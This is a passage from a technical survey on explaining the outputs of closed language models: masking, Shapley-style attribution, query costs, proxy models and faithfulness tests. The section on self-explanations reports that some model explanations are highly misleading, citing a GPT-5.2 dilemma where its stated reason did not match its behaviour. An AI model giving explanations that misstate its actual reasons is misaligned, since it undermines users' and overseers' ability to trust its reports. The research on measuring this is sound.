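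Their test of "faithfulness" correlates these scores with the three models' published accuracy on other tasks. This doesn't measure faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because a model can be accurate whether or not someone has explained it correctly. The correlation of 0.994 also comes from only three points, two of which have the same score. Three points of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation this strong about 7% of the time.

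The repeatability results are more informative. The team ran the analysis ten times on "What is the meaning of life?" and measured how much each word's score varied. The standard deviation was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1. In another test, they added one unimportant token to the end of each prompt and measured the overlap between the sets of important words before and after, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two.

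### Learning which sentences belong together

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* presents ESCI, which replaces most queries to the closed model with training on its past answers. It trains two small networks. The first assigns an energy $E(x, y)$ to a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and learns to make the energy low when they belong together. For each real pair, training minimises

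$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum_{(x',y')} e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the pairs. The sum covers false pairs, such as answers written by people or other models, and parts of responses matched with the wrong prompt. Both kinds matter. When the energy network learned only to recognise the closed model's answers, it told a sentence's true source from a distractor on the same topic 57% of the time. Adding the mismatched parts raised this to 95%.

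The second network, the interpreter, selects the prompt sentences responsible for a chosen sentence in the answer. It learns to make the energy low for the selected sentences and high for the rest, with a penalty for selecting too many. Training takes about 20,000 queries, but generating an explanation afterward takes none.

ESCI learns mainly from association, so it can give credit to a sentence that has no effect on the closed model's output, as conditional replacement can. An optional training stage that queries the model with masked prompts may help, but the paper describes the method as observational, not causal.

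The researchers asked models to write biographies from lists of facts. They kept only the facts that a method had selected and measured how much of the target sentence reappeared in a new biography. Then they removed those facts, kept the rest, and measured again. The difference between the two results is the faithfulness gap, and a larger gap is better. The table shows the gap for Gemma-2-9B under three scoring functions.

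| Method | Logical implication | Embedding similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own explanation | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| Matching similar strings | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

A different method scores best in each column. The researchers prefer logical implication because it ignores differences in wording, and on that measure ESCI comes reasonably close to LIME. On the other two measures, a simple search for similar strings does much better than ESCI, but the model often copies facts word for word in this task, which favours string matching. Whether one text-only method is "more faithful" than another can therefore depend entirely on the scoring function.

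### When the model reasons out of sight

Repeated sampling averages over a model's hidden reasoning, so it can measure the total effect of removing a sentence from the prompt, but not how much of that effect comes from a change in the reasoning.

Some of the text that decides an answer may not be in the prompt. A model might generate a wrong rule about drug doses while reasoning and base its answer on it. An attribution can divide credit only among the parts of the prompt, so the rule never receives a score. With an open-weight model, a researcher could delete that step of the reasoning and let the model continue. Users of an API that hides the reasoning can't see the step or delete it.

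Reasoning may also make masking less effective. A model that reasons through a letter with a missing word may guess the word from its context. The word would then score close to zero, even if the model relied on it when it was present.

### Asking the model

Asking the model which parts of the prompt mattered takes only one query and doesn't require masking any text. However, Leap points out that the new question influences the reply.

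Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with the model's own ranking of what mattered in its input. They numbered the parts of each news article, gave the model its own summary and asked it to rank the most important parts. They scored both methods by the area under the curve in a test that removes text, as MExGen itself does, which may give MExGen an advantage. With Granite-3.3, a small open-weight model, MExGen scored about twice as high when it used log probabilities (19.0 against 9.5 on one dataset). Its lead was smaller with text-only scoring (15.4 against 12.4). For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on longer articles, the scores were nearly equal, at 14.1 and 13.5.

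Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test without masking. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar case that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

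$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, it provides a third of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information. The conclusion held when the predictors received the models' reasoning traces instead of explanations.

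But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Researchers disagree about how models produce the useful explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers genuine introspection unlikely, and notes that asking for an explanation can itself influence the decision. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The result is evidence against the idea that a model merely invents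 a sensible story, since a stronger model should be able to invent one at least as good. But it doesn't prove introspection, because a model might rely on the same tendencies when it explains a case as when it judges one, without any record of how it reached its answer.

A model's reports about its own state, such as "I'm uncertain", seem less dependable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes how a change of wording can shift these reports while the underlying state stays the same. This is a problem for using a model's stated confidence as a scoring function.

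The best reason to use self-explanations is that people can check them. One way is to ask the model for a small edit to the prompt that would change its answer, and then submit the edited prompt. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at proposing edits that change their decisions. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful.

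Another check is to insert a word into many prompts and record whether it changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds on a measure of this kind, the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose that 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. The correlation is then

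$$\frac{15 \times 70 - 5 \times 10}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 25 \times 75}} \approx 0.58$$

A model can't do well by mentioning everything, because its mentions then wouldn't distinguish the words that had an effect from those that didn't. The paper rewards models during training when influence and mention agree, which requires the ability to train the model. Measuring that agreement takes only ordinary queries, but if the model's answers vary randomly, the researcher must repeat the queries to tell a real effect from chance.

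A researcher can also use the model's reply to decide what to mask. If the reply lists five of a letter's 20 sentences, masking only those five takes 4,800 queries instead of 16,800, at 800 answers for each masked version and for the intact prompt. This may miss a sentence that influenced the answer but isn't listed in the reply.

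## How can the number of paid queries be reduced?

Every masked prompt is a separate paid request, so the cost of an attribution grows with the number of masks and the number of answers per mask. Researchers have found ways to learn more from each mask and to run most of the masked prompts on a cheaper model.

### What an attribution costs

Sending a model 1,000 masked versions of a 1,000-token prompt uses about a million input tokens, or fewer if masking deletes words. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens, so the input costs about $2. Collecting 800 answers to each masked prompt, enough to detect small changes in an uncertain answer, raises the input cost to $1,600. Output costs $10 per million tokens, so 800,000 answers of 500 tokens each would add $4,000.

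A regression on random masks avoids most of this expense. For a 20-sentence prompt, it reaches about the same precision with 1,600 single answers, which cost roughly $3 in input tokens.

OpenAI also offers a discount on input that its servers have recently processed and cached, charging $0.10 per million tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. If all the repeats of each masked prompt qualified, the $1,600 would fall to about $80. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same standard prices, and according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, eligible background requests cost 40% less if they can wait up to eight hours. GPT-6 Luna input costs $0.10 per million tokens without a discount, but the attribution would then explain GPT-6 Luna instead.

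### Finding the few effects that matter

LIME and Kernel SHAP give each feature a single score, which hides the effects of combinations. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are praise only when they appear together. A regression could include a term for every combination, but 100 features have nearly 80 million combinations of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching through them all by assuming that only a few have a large effect.

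SPEX writes the score of the visible features $S$ as a sum over all possible combinations $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

The coefficients $F(T)$ form a Fourier transform of the score. For the three-patch scan, the coefficient is 1.5 for the empty combination, −2 for patch 1 and 0.5 for patch 2, and the other five are zero. Anyone who knows the large coefficients can calculate the Shapley values without more queries:

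$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For the scan, this gives the familiar 4, −1 and 0.

To find the large coefficients, SPEX designs its masks in advance:

1. It combines a few random patterns in every possible way to make a set of masks. The scores from such a set reveal only sums of coefficients, but if few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one of them.
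2. It flips a chosen group of features in every mask, hiding the visible ones and revealing the hidden ones, and queries the model again. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if the group contains an odd number of the features in $T$. After enough flips, the pattern of signs identifies $T$. SPEX takes the groups from an error-correcting code, so it can still identify $T$ when the scores are noisy.
3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other sums, which may leave another large one on its own, and repeats the search.

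The number of queries SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 takes only 50% more queries. But *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number for 100 features at about 20,000, which would cost $40 for a 1,000-token prompt on GPT-6.1 Sol. SPEX costs much less than methods that check every combination of features, but more than LIME.

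ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries for equally accurate results. It relies on a second regularity, that a combination with a large effect usually contains smaller combinations that also have large effects. In two tasks, when Butler and colleagues removed one feature from a leading combination, the remainder was also among the leading combinations more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction by adding up many small decision trees, are good at learning this structure. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on random masks, fits the trees to the scores, calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest ones. In the team's tests, keeping about 200 was enough. An optional regression then adjusts the values of the kept coefficients.

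Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ features, which is 173 to 691 masks for a letter of 20 sentences and about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. With the same masks, ProxySPEX predicted the model's scores on new masks about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that sets small effects to zero. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped.

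Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a closed model, GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" is true. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found that both uses of "trolley" in combination with "pulling" and "lever" had a negative effect, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

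Both methods can fail if their assumptions are wrong. SPEX needs a small number of large effects, and in simulations the trees did badly when large combinations of features had no important parts. Both methods also need a numerical score for every mask. The experiments used a logit or the probability of the original answer, so users of a text-only API would need a scoring function instead. The tests used masks that hide about half the features, where missingness bias is often large. A method can predict the scores on such masks very well and still credit the words with effects that the masking caused.

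### Removing one passage at a time

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out attribution. A passage's score is the amount by which removing it lowers the log probability of the model's original answer:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus s_i)$$

where $R$ is the answer, $Q$ the question, $C$ the full context and $s_i$ the passage.

Removing a passage leaves the text before it unchanged, so a computer can reuse its earlier work on that text. This saves about half of the computation without changing the scores. API customers don't control the provider's servers, but they may benefit from the discount on cached input.

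AttriBoT also scores paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones, much as MExGen does. This works because a paragraph's score closely matched the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

The largest savings come from using a smaller model in the same family. It can do all the scoring in place of the large model, by calculating how probable the large model's answer is with each passage removed, or it can select passages for the large model to score again. When small models kept half of the passages, they retained 90% of the important ones. The large model then needs half as many API queries, each with a prompt half as long, so it processes a quarter of the input tokens. Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster.

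To test these shortcuts, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel first computed the large model's own leave-one-out scores, then checked whether the shortcuts found the same passages that stood out. This is a good test because it compares the shortcuts with the model's own scores and doesn't rely on people's judgments of which passages should matter. But the large models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and anyone can download smaller models from the same families. A closed model may have no smaller version available, and an API that returns only text doesn't provide the log probabilities needed for a second round of scoring.

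### Explaining a cheaper model

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly tested proxy models for closed models. They note that LIME can cost more than it saves. For example, a customer who wants to shorten a prompt might explain 50 test inputs with 1,000 masks each, which takes 50,000 queries and, by their estimate, costs more than $100 on GPT-4o. They instead run LIME or Kernel SHAP on a small model, after two checks.

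The first check compares the models on a whole task. The team defines fidelity as how often the linear model from LIME or Kernel SHAP correctly predicts the target's answers on masked inputs. They take inputs on which the proxy and the target give the same answer, explain both models, and calculate

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{target}}(x_i)$$

Here $q_{\text{proxy}}$ is the fidelity of the proxy's explanation and $q_{\text{target}}$ that of the target's own, both measured against the target's answers. After each input, they update a 95% confidence interval for the average difference:

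$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ the number of inputs so far and $t$ a constant of about 2. The proxy passes when the whole interval lies above zero. It fails if the interval lies below zero, or if 50 inputs don't settle the matter.

Suppose the target's own explanations have a fidelity of 90% and the proxy's have 86%. The average difference is then $0.86 - 0.81 = 0.05$. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 after 20 inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.097, so the proxy passes. Checking the interval after every input makes a poor proxy more likely to pass by luck than checking it once.

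The second check happens each time a user wants an explanation. It sends one query to the target and compares the target's answer with the proxy's. If the answers match, the user explains the proxy. Otherwise, the user pays for a full explanation of the target.

### Results of the screening

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. The main tests used 2,210 film-review sentences (SST), 1,321 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 200 questions with short written answers (Natural Questions). Each explanation used 1,000 masks. The table shows how often LIME's linear model predicted GPT-4o's answers when built from GPT-4o itself and when built from Qwen2.5-7B.

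| Task | From GPT-4o | From Qwen2.5-7B | Fidelity retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.7% | 89.6% | 98% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 80.8% | 92% |
| Natural Questions | 97.7% | 89.4% | 92% |

The team reports over 90% of the fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. This cost is GPT-4o's average across the three tasks and both methods, counting proxies run on the researchers' own computers as free. If they paid API prices for the best proxy, the average would be 12.6%. Costs were highest on MMLU, at about 18% even with a free proxy, because the models disagreed more often and more inputs needed a full explanation. An earlier version of the paper (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a cost of 11%. Its GPT-4o results on SST and MMLU are the same, so the difference comes from the written answers.

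Screening can require full explanations of the target on 50 inputs, which could cost $100 on GPT-6.1 Sol with 1,000-token prompts. Explaining the target on a single letter would cost $2, so screening saves money only when there are many inputs from the same task.

On average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed the task-level check retained at least 90% of the fidelity, and the rest still retained more than 89% on average. The check was less reliable at passing suitable proxies. It passed 76% to 80% of them with LIME and 96% to 97% with Kernel SHAP.

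The fidelity measure can overstate how good an explanation is. If GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 80% of the masked inputs, an explanation that always predicts that answer is right 80% of the time, even if its attributions are nonsense. Starting from GPT-4o's original answer probably accounts for much of the fidelity measured on high-school chemistry questions. Without the second check, LIME explanations from Qwen2.5-7B predicted 58.6% of GPT-4o's answers, compared with 73.4% on the questions where the two models agreed. But the fidelity of explanations from the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B also rose, from 49.5% to 69.4%, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations.

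### Do proxy explanations help in practice?

The team then used proxy explanations to edit prompts for GPT-4o. In the first test, the team removed worked examples from the prompts, starting with the least important according to Kernel SHAP, and measured how many could be removed while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. The table shows the average results over eight tasks. AttnComp and LLMLingua are existing methods for shortening prompts.

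| Method | Examples removed |
|---|---|
| Random deletion | 45.9% |
| LLMLingua | 50.3% |
| AttnComp, using the proxy | 50.6% |
| Proxy explanations | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o's own explanations | 60.5% |

The researchers describe this as 91.3% of what GPT-4o's own explanations achieve. But random deletion already achieves a lot, and the proxy provides about 65% of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations provide.

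In the second test, they added harmful examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. Accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, was then 90.7% with proxy explanations and 91.5% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 79.6% when examples were deleted at random. The gap between proxy explanations and GPT-4o's own was even smaller on the other two datasets.

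These are the most convincing results in the paper because they measure an explanation's usefulness by GPT-4o's own performance. However, the task is fairly easy for a proxy. A misleading example is likely to harm most models, so a proxy can find it without using the rest of the prompt as GPT-4o does.

### One query to the closed model

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once, to get its answer. It then gives the masked prompts to an open-weight model, Qwen-8B, and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer each time. A weighted regression turns the changes in probability into scores, as in LIME. The method measures how close each masked prompt is to the original using rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode the positions of tokens. It reports each feature's share of the total absolute effect, so it can't show which features made the answer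 less probable.

Picov and Goru compared it with gSMILE, which queries the closed model (here GPT-4o mini) for every mask. They took 50 MMLU questions, marked the five words in each that they considered most influential, and used 60 masks per question.

| Measure | gSMILE on GPT-4o mini | RoPE-LIME on Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.368 | 0.508 |
| Overlap with the marked words | 0.248 | 0.364 |
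| AUROC | 0.431 | 0.563 |

F1 combines the share of selected words that were marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. AUROC is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores get 0.5. On AUROC, gSMILE scored below chance and RoPE-LIME only slightly above it. Picov and Goru call the absolute performance modest.

They also propose Sparse-K sampling, which chooses masks so that the number needed grows slowly with the number of features. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, it found more of the annotated sentences than leave-one-out. For inputs of 9 to 11 sentences, Sparse-K's F1 was 0.455, compared with 0.272 for leave-one-out. They reported the best of several settings for each length, which makes the advantage look somewhat larger than it would be on new data.

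Comparing the explanations with human labels tests whether they are plausible, not whether they identify what GPT-4o mini relied on. The marked words are those that two researchers considered influential. The sentences marked in HotpotQA contain the facts needed for the answer, but a model may have already learned the answer in training. If Qwen-8B gives more weight to the words people notice, RoPE-LIME will score higher even if GPT-4o mini relied on other words.

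### Networks that predict attributions

Another way to reduce paid queries is to train a network, called an explainer, to produce the attributions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a network that reads a text and predicts the Shapley values for another model's classification of it. About 5,000 training examples were enough for accurate predictions, but each model to be explained needs its own training set. If each example required querying the model with 1,000 masked versions of a 1,000-token prompt, the set would cost $10,000 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Explaining 5,000 prompts directly would cost the same, so the explainer would save money only if it were used on more than 5,000 prompts.

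*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* presents ESCI, an explainer that is cheaper to train because it doesn't need ready-made attributions. The paper reports tests on GPT-4o mini and two open-weight models treated as closed.

For images and sound, the Indian Institute of Science's *Opening the Black Box without Gradients* presents DAX, which trains two networks together using only queries to the closed model. One learns to imitate that model near the input, and the other learns a mask that keeps the parts of the input needed for the model's decision. People found DAX's explanations more interpretable than those of several alternatives, but this too is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

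If the provider changes the closed model, researchers have to buy new training data for any of these explainers. They must also check whether the provider's terms allow training on its outputs.

### Can two models agree for different reasons?

Proxy explanations rely on the assumption that if a proxy gives the same answers as the closed model, it does so for the same reasons. The three-patch scan shows how this assumption can fail. The closed classifier gives the patches values of 4, −1 and 0. Suppose a proxy gives them 4, 0 and −1, and both models predict "tumour" only when the score is above zero.

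| Visible patches | Closed model's score | Proxy's score | Prediction of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | healthy |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | tumour |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | healthy |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | healthy |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | tumour |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | tumour |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | healthy |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | tumour |

The two models agree on the full scan, and the proxy's explanation correctly predicts all eight of the closed model's answers. It would pass both of Liu, Yu and colleagues' checks with a fidelity of 100%. But the explanation gives no weight to patch 2 and treats patch 3 as evidence against a tumour, although the closed model does not use patch 3.

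Two models can give the same answers even when their scores differ. Shapley values depend only on a model's scores for the masked inputs, so two models with identical scores on every mask have identical Shapley values. If the API provides scores, comparing them is therefore a much stronger test of whether the models' Shapley values match than comparing answers.

Real models often disagree in this way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared small models for tabular data, including decision trees and linear models, on 24 datasets. Among pairs that made the same predictions, 35.4% ranked the features very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). In one example, two models rated a defendant high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

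Models of the same type agreed much more closely, which gives some support to using proxies for language models, since most language models are transformers trained on similar text. Liu, Yu and colleagues rely on this similarity, citing research that finds different language models behave alike on similar inputs. But a shared design doesn't guarantee similar attributions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports noticeable differences between the attributions of equally good models, with the largest coming from different random starting weights. Rauba and colleagues also found low agreement between language models, though sampling noise may explain part of the disagreement.

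A closed model and its proxy could agree on every ordinary prompt but respond differently to prompts with missing or altered words. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes a similar case, in which decision-making systems behaved identically in their usual environment but had different attributions, and then behaved differently when the environment changed.

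Liu, Yu and colleagues say they screen proxies because models don't always align. They reasonably argue that disagreement on an answer is a sign that two models behave differently on nearby inputs. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they behave alike, since even two models that guess at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no task. The researchers also expect small proxies to match the closed model less well on problems that need difficult reasoning. On these problems, their method returns to the closed model if the answers differ, but it can't detect when both models reach the same answer in different ways.

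Passing the task-level check is evidence that, on average for that task, a proxy's explanations predict the target's answers on masked inputs nearly as well as the target's own explanations do. It is weak evidence about any one input. If a proxy retained all the fidelity on 90% of inputs and 30% on the rest, the average would still be about 93%. Passing also doesn't establish that individual scores are right, as the scan shows. These limits may be acceptable for shortening prompts, where a mistake wastes a few tokens, but not for telling a patient why a closed model reached its conclusion.

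When the reasons for an answer matter, a researcher can use the proxy, like a model's own explanation, to choose what to test on the closed model. If the proxy selects five of a letter's 20 sentences, the researcher can test only those. With 800 answers per version and 1,000-token prompts, this costs about $10 in input tokens on GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $34 for testing all 20. Another 800 queries with the other 15 sentences hidden together would show whether the proxy missed something important, unless the effects of those sentences cancel out or the gaps themselves change the answer.

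## How can an explanation be checked without opening the model?

An attribution implies that hiding high-scoring features will change the output more than hiding the others. A user of a closed model can test this with ordinary queries, but the usual tests rely on masked inputs, which may have already distorted the explanation. Other checks avoid part of this problem, and statistical tests can show whether the features would be ranked the same way in another run.

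### Hiding the highest-ranked features

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for images, deletion and insertion. Deletion hides the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the probability of the original prediction. With $d$ features, and $p_k$ the probability after hiding the first $k$, the area under the curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

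A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and reveals the features in the same order. A good ranking then makes the probability rise early, so a larger area is better.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two simpler measures. If $r$ is the set of highest-ranked words in the input $x$, then

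$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should almost preserve it. DeYoung's team also averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on one cut-off. Some later papers reverse the subtraction for sufficiency, so readers have to check whether a higher or lower score is better.

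In the three-patch brain scan without drift, the correct ranking is patch 1 (the tumour), patch 3 (irrelevant), then patch 2 (healthy-looking tissue). Hiding patch 1 lowers the probability of "tumour" from 95% to 27%, so patch 1 has a comprehensiveness of 0.68. Showing only patch 1 gives 98%, so its sufficiency is −0.03. Deleting the patches one by one in the ranked order changes the probability from 95% to 27%, 27% and then 50%, and the area under this deletion curve is 0.42.

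These tests also work with an API that returns only text. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that requests ten answers to each masked prompt from an OpenAI model and uses the share that meet a rule, such as containing "no", as the probability. Users can group words as they like, and the tool then draws deletion and insertion curves. In one example, GPT-4o mini advised a customer who disliked raw meat against a restaurant that served only steak tartare. Splitting the key sentences into phrases raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96.

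The curves support only the conclusion that the output changed when those phrases were missing, which is weaker than the developer's conclusion that the model had followed the correct reasoning. The curves are also noisy, since a share estimated from ten answers can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

### Why a wrong explanation can pass

Suppose again that patch 3 is irrelevant, but hiding it causes drift that lowers the scan's tumour score by 5, while hiding the other patches causes no drift. Patch 3 then wrongly ranks first. The table compares this ranking with the correct one on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each computed from the ranking's top patch.

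| Test | Better score | No drift: tumour first | No drift: patch 3 first | Drift: tumour first | Drift: patch 3 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Sufficiency | Lower | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

All four tests give the correct ranking the better score when there is no drift and the worse score when there is. The black square over patch 3 distorts the test scores in the same way that it distorted the attributions.

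*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes a related criticism, that such tests mainly measure their own similarity to the explanation method. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of ERASER's seven datasets. It may have found the most influential words, but it also had an advantage over the gradient and attention scores it was compared with, because LIME and comprehensiveness both work by hiding words. The fidelity measure that Liu and colleagues used to screen proxy models has the same weakness, because it checks predictions on the same kind of masked inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP learn from. The improvement in sufficiency that Sridhar and colleagues reported for MCal has this weakness too.

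Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a score can rise without any improvement in the explanation. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The program passes complete texts to the classifier as usual, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. For the other two kinds of input, the program returns whatever probability gives the best score. If the classifier is 70% confident in its prediction for a review and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The program changes the 40% to 0%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7.

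On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one set of explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than LIME's 0.38 without it. Judging explanations with a separate model trained on masked text didn't prevent inflated scores. Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal scores from such a model by choosing words that encode the prediction. For example, a full stop could stand for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

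Even without deliberate manipulation, the choice of fill can determine which method ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that their ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on the fill. The paper also proved that this happens even with linear models. For the score $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (4, 1), setting a feature to zero lowers the score by 4 for the first feature and 3 for the second, so the first matters more. Adding noise of size $\xi$ to a feature changes the score by $\xi$ for the first and $3\xi$ for the second, so the second matters more. Zero fills therefore favour methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, while noise favours methods that report the weight alone.

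Insertion gave more consistent rankings, but this was because about 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution. It therefore mostly rewarded methods whose first few patches made the image look normal again. Picard's team also found that fills that remove more information tend to produce stranger images. Their own fill improves this trade-off, but creating it requires access to the network's internal activations.

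Two explanations may get different test scores only because the test hides more text for one than for the other. For example, if a test hides each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, it will on average hide twice as many tokens for an explanation with an average score of 0.6 as for one with an average of 0.3. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such differences in lost information can penalise methods unfairly, and adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

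Comparing an explanation with random rankings is a useful minimum check. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that many existing tests of image explanations often fail to separate valid methods from randomly generated maps. Testing with several fills can also expose rankings that depend on one of them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, compares black, white, each image's darkest value and attention masking. An API user can try the first three. If the results disagree, it is safest to read each score as faithfulness under one particular protocol, which is how *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes its own scores.

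### ROAD: removing pixels without leaving an outline

ROAR retrains the model on altered images, so it can't be used on a closed model. Its scores can also mislead, because the outline of the erased pixels can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks, which show only where pixels were erased. The network identified the correct class out of ten almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

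They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third would cancel the second, but it is zero when the mask is plainly visible in the image, as with a constant fill.

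The Remove and Debias (ROAD) method makes the mask harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four side neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four corner ones. If the side neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the corner ones 60, the new pixel has a brightness of 100. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the averaging equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

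ROAD's fill made the results much more consistent. A good explanation should do well whether the test removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a constant fill, the two tests' rankings of eight attribution methods had a correlation of about zero. With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The rankings with and without retraining were also similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. Skipping retraining cut the computing time to less than 1% of ROAR's.

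ROAD needs only altered images and the model's predicted classes, so it can be used through an API. It compares accuracy over a collection of images, so it can rank attribution methods but can't verify a single explanation. Testing two methods on 1,000 images at ten removal levels takes 20,000 queries, plus those needed to compute the attributions.

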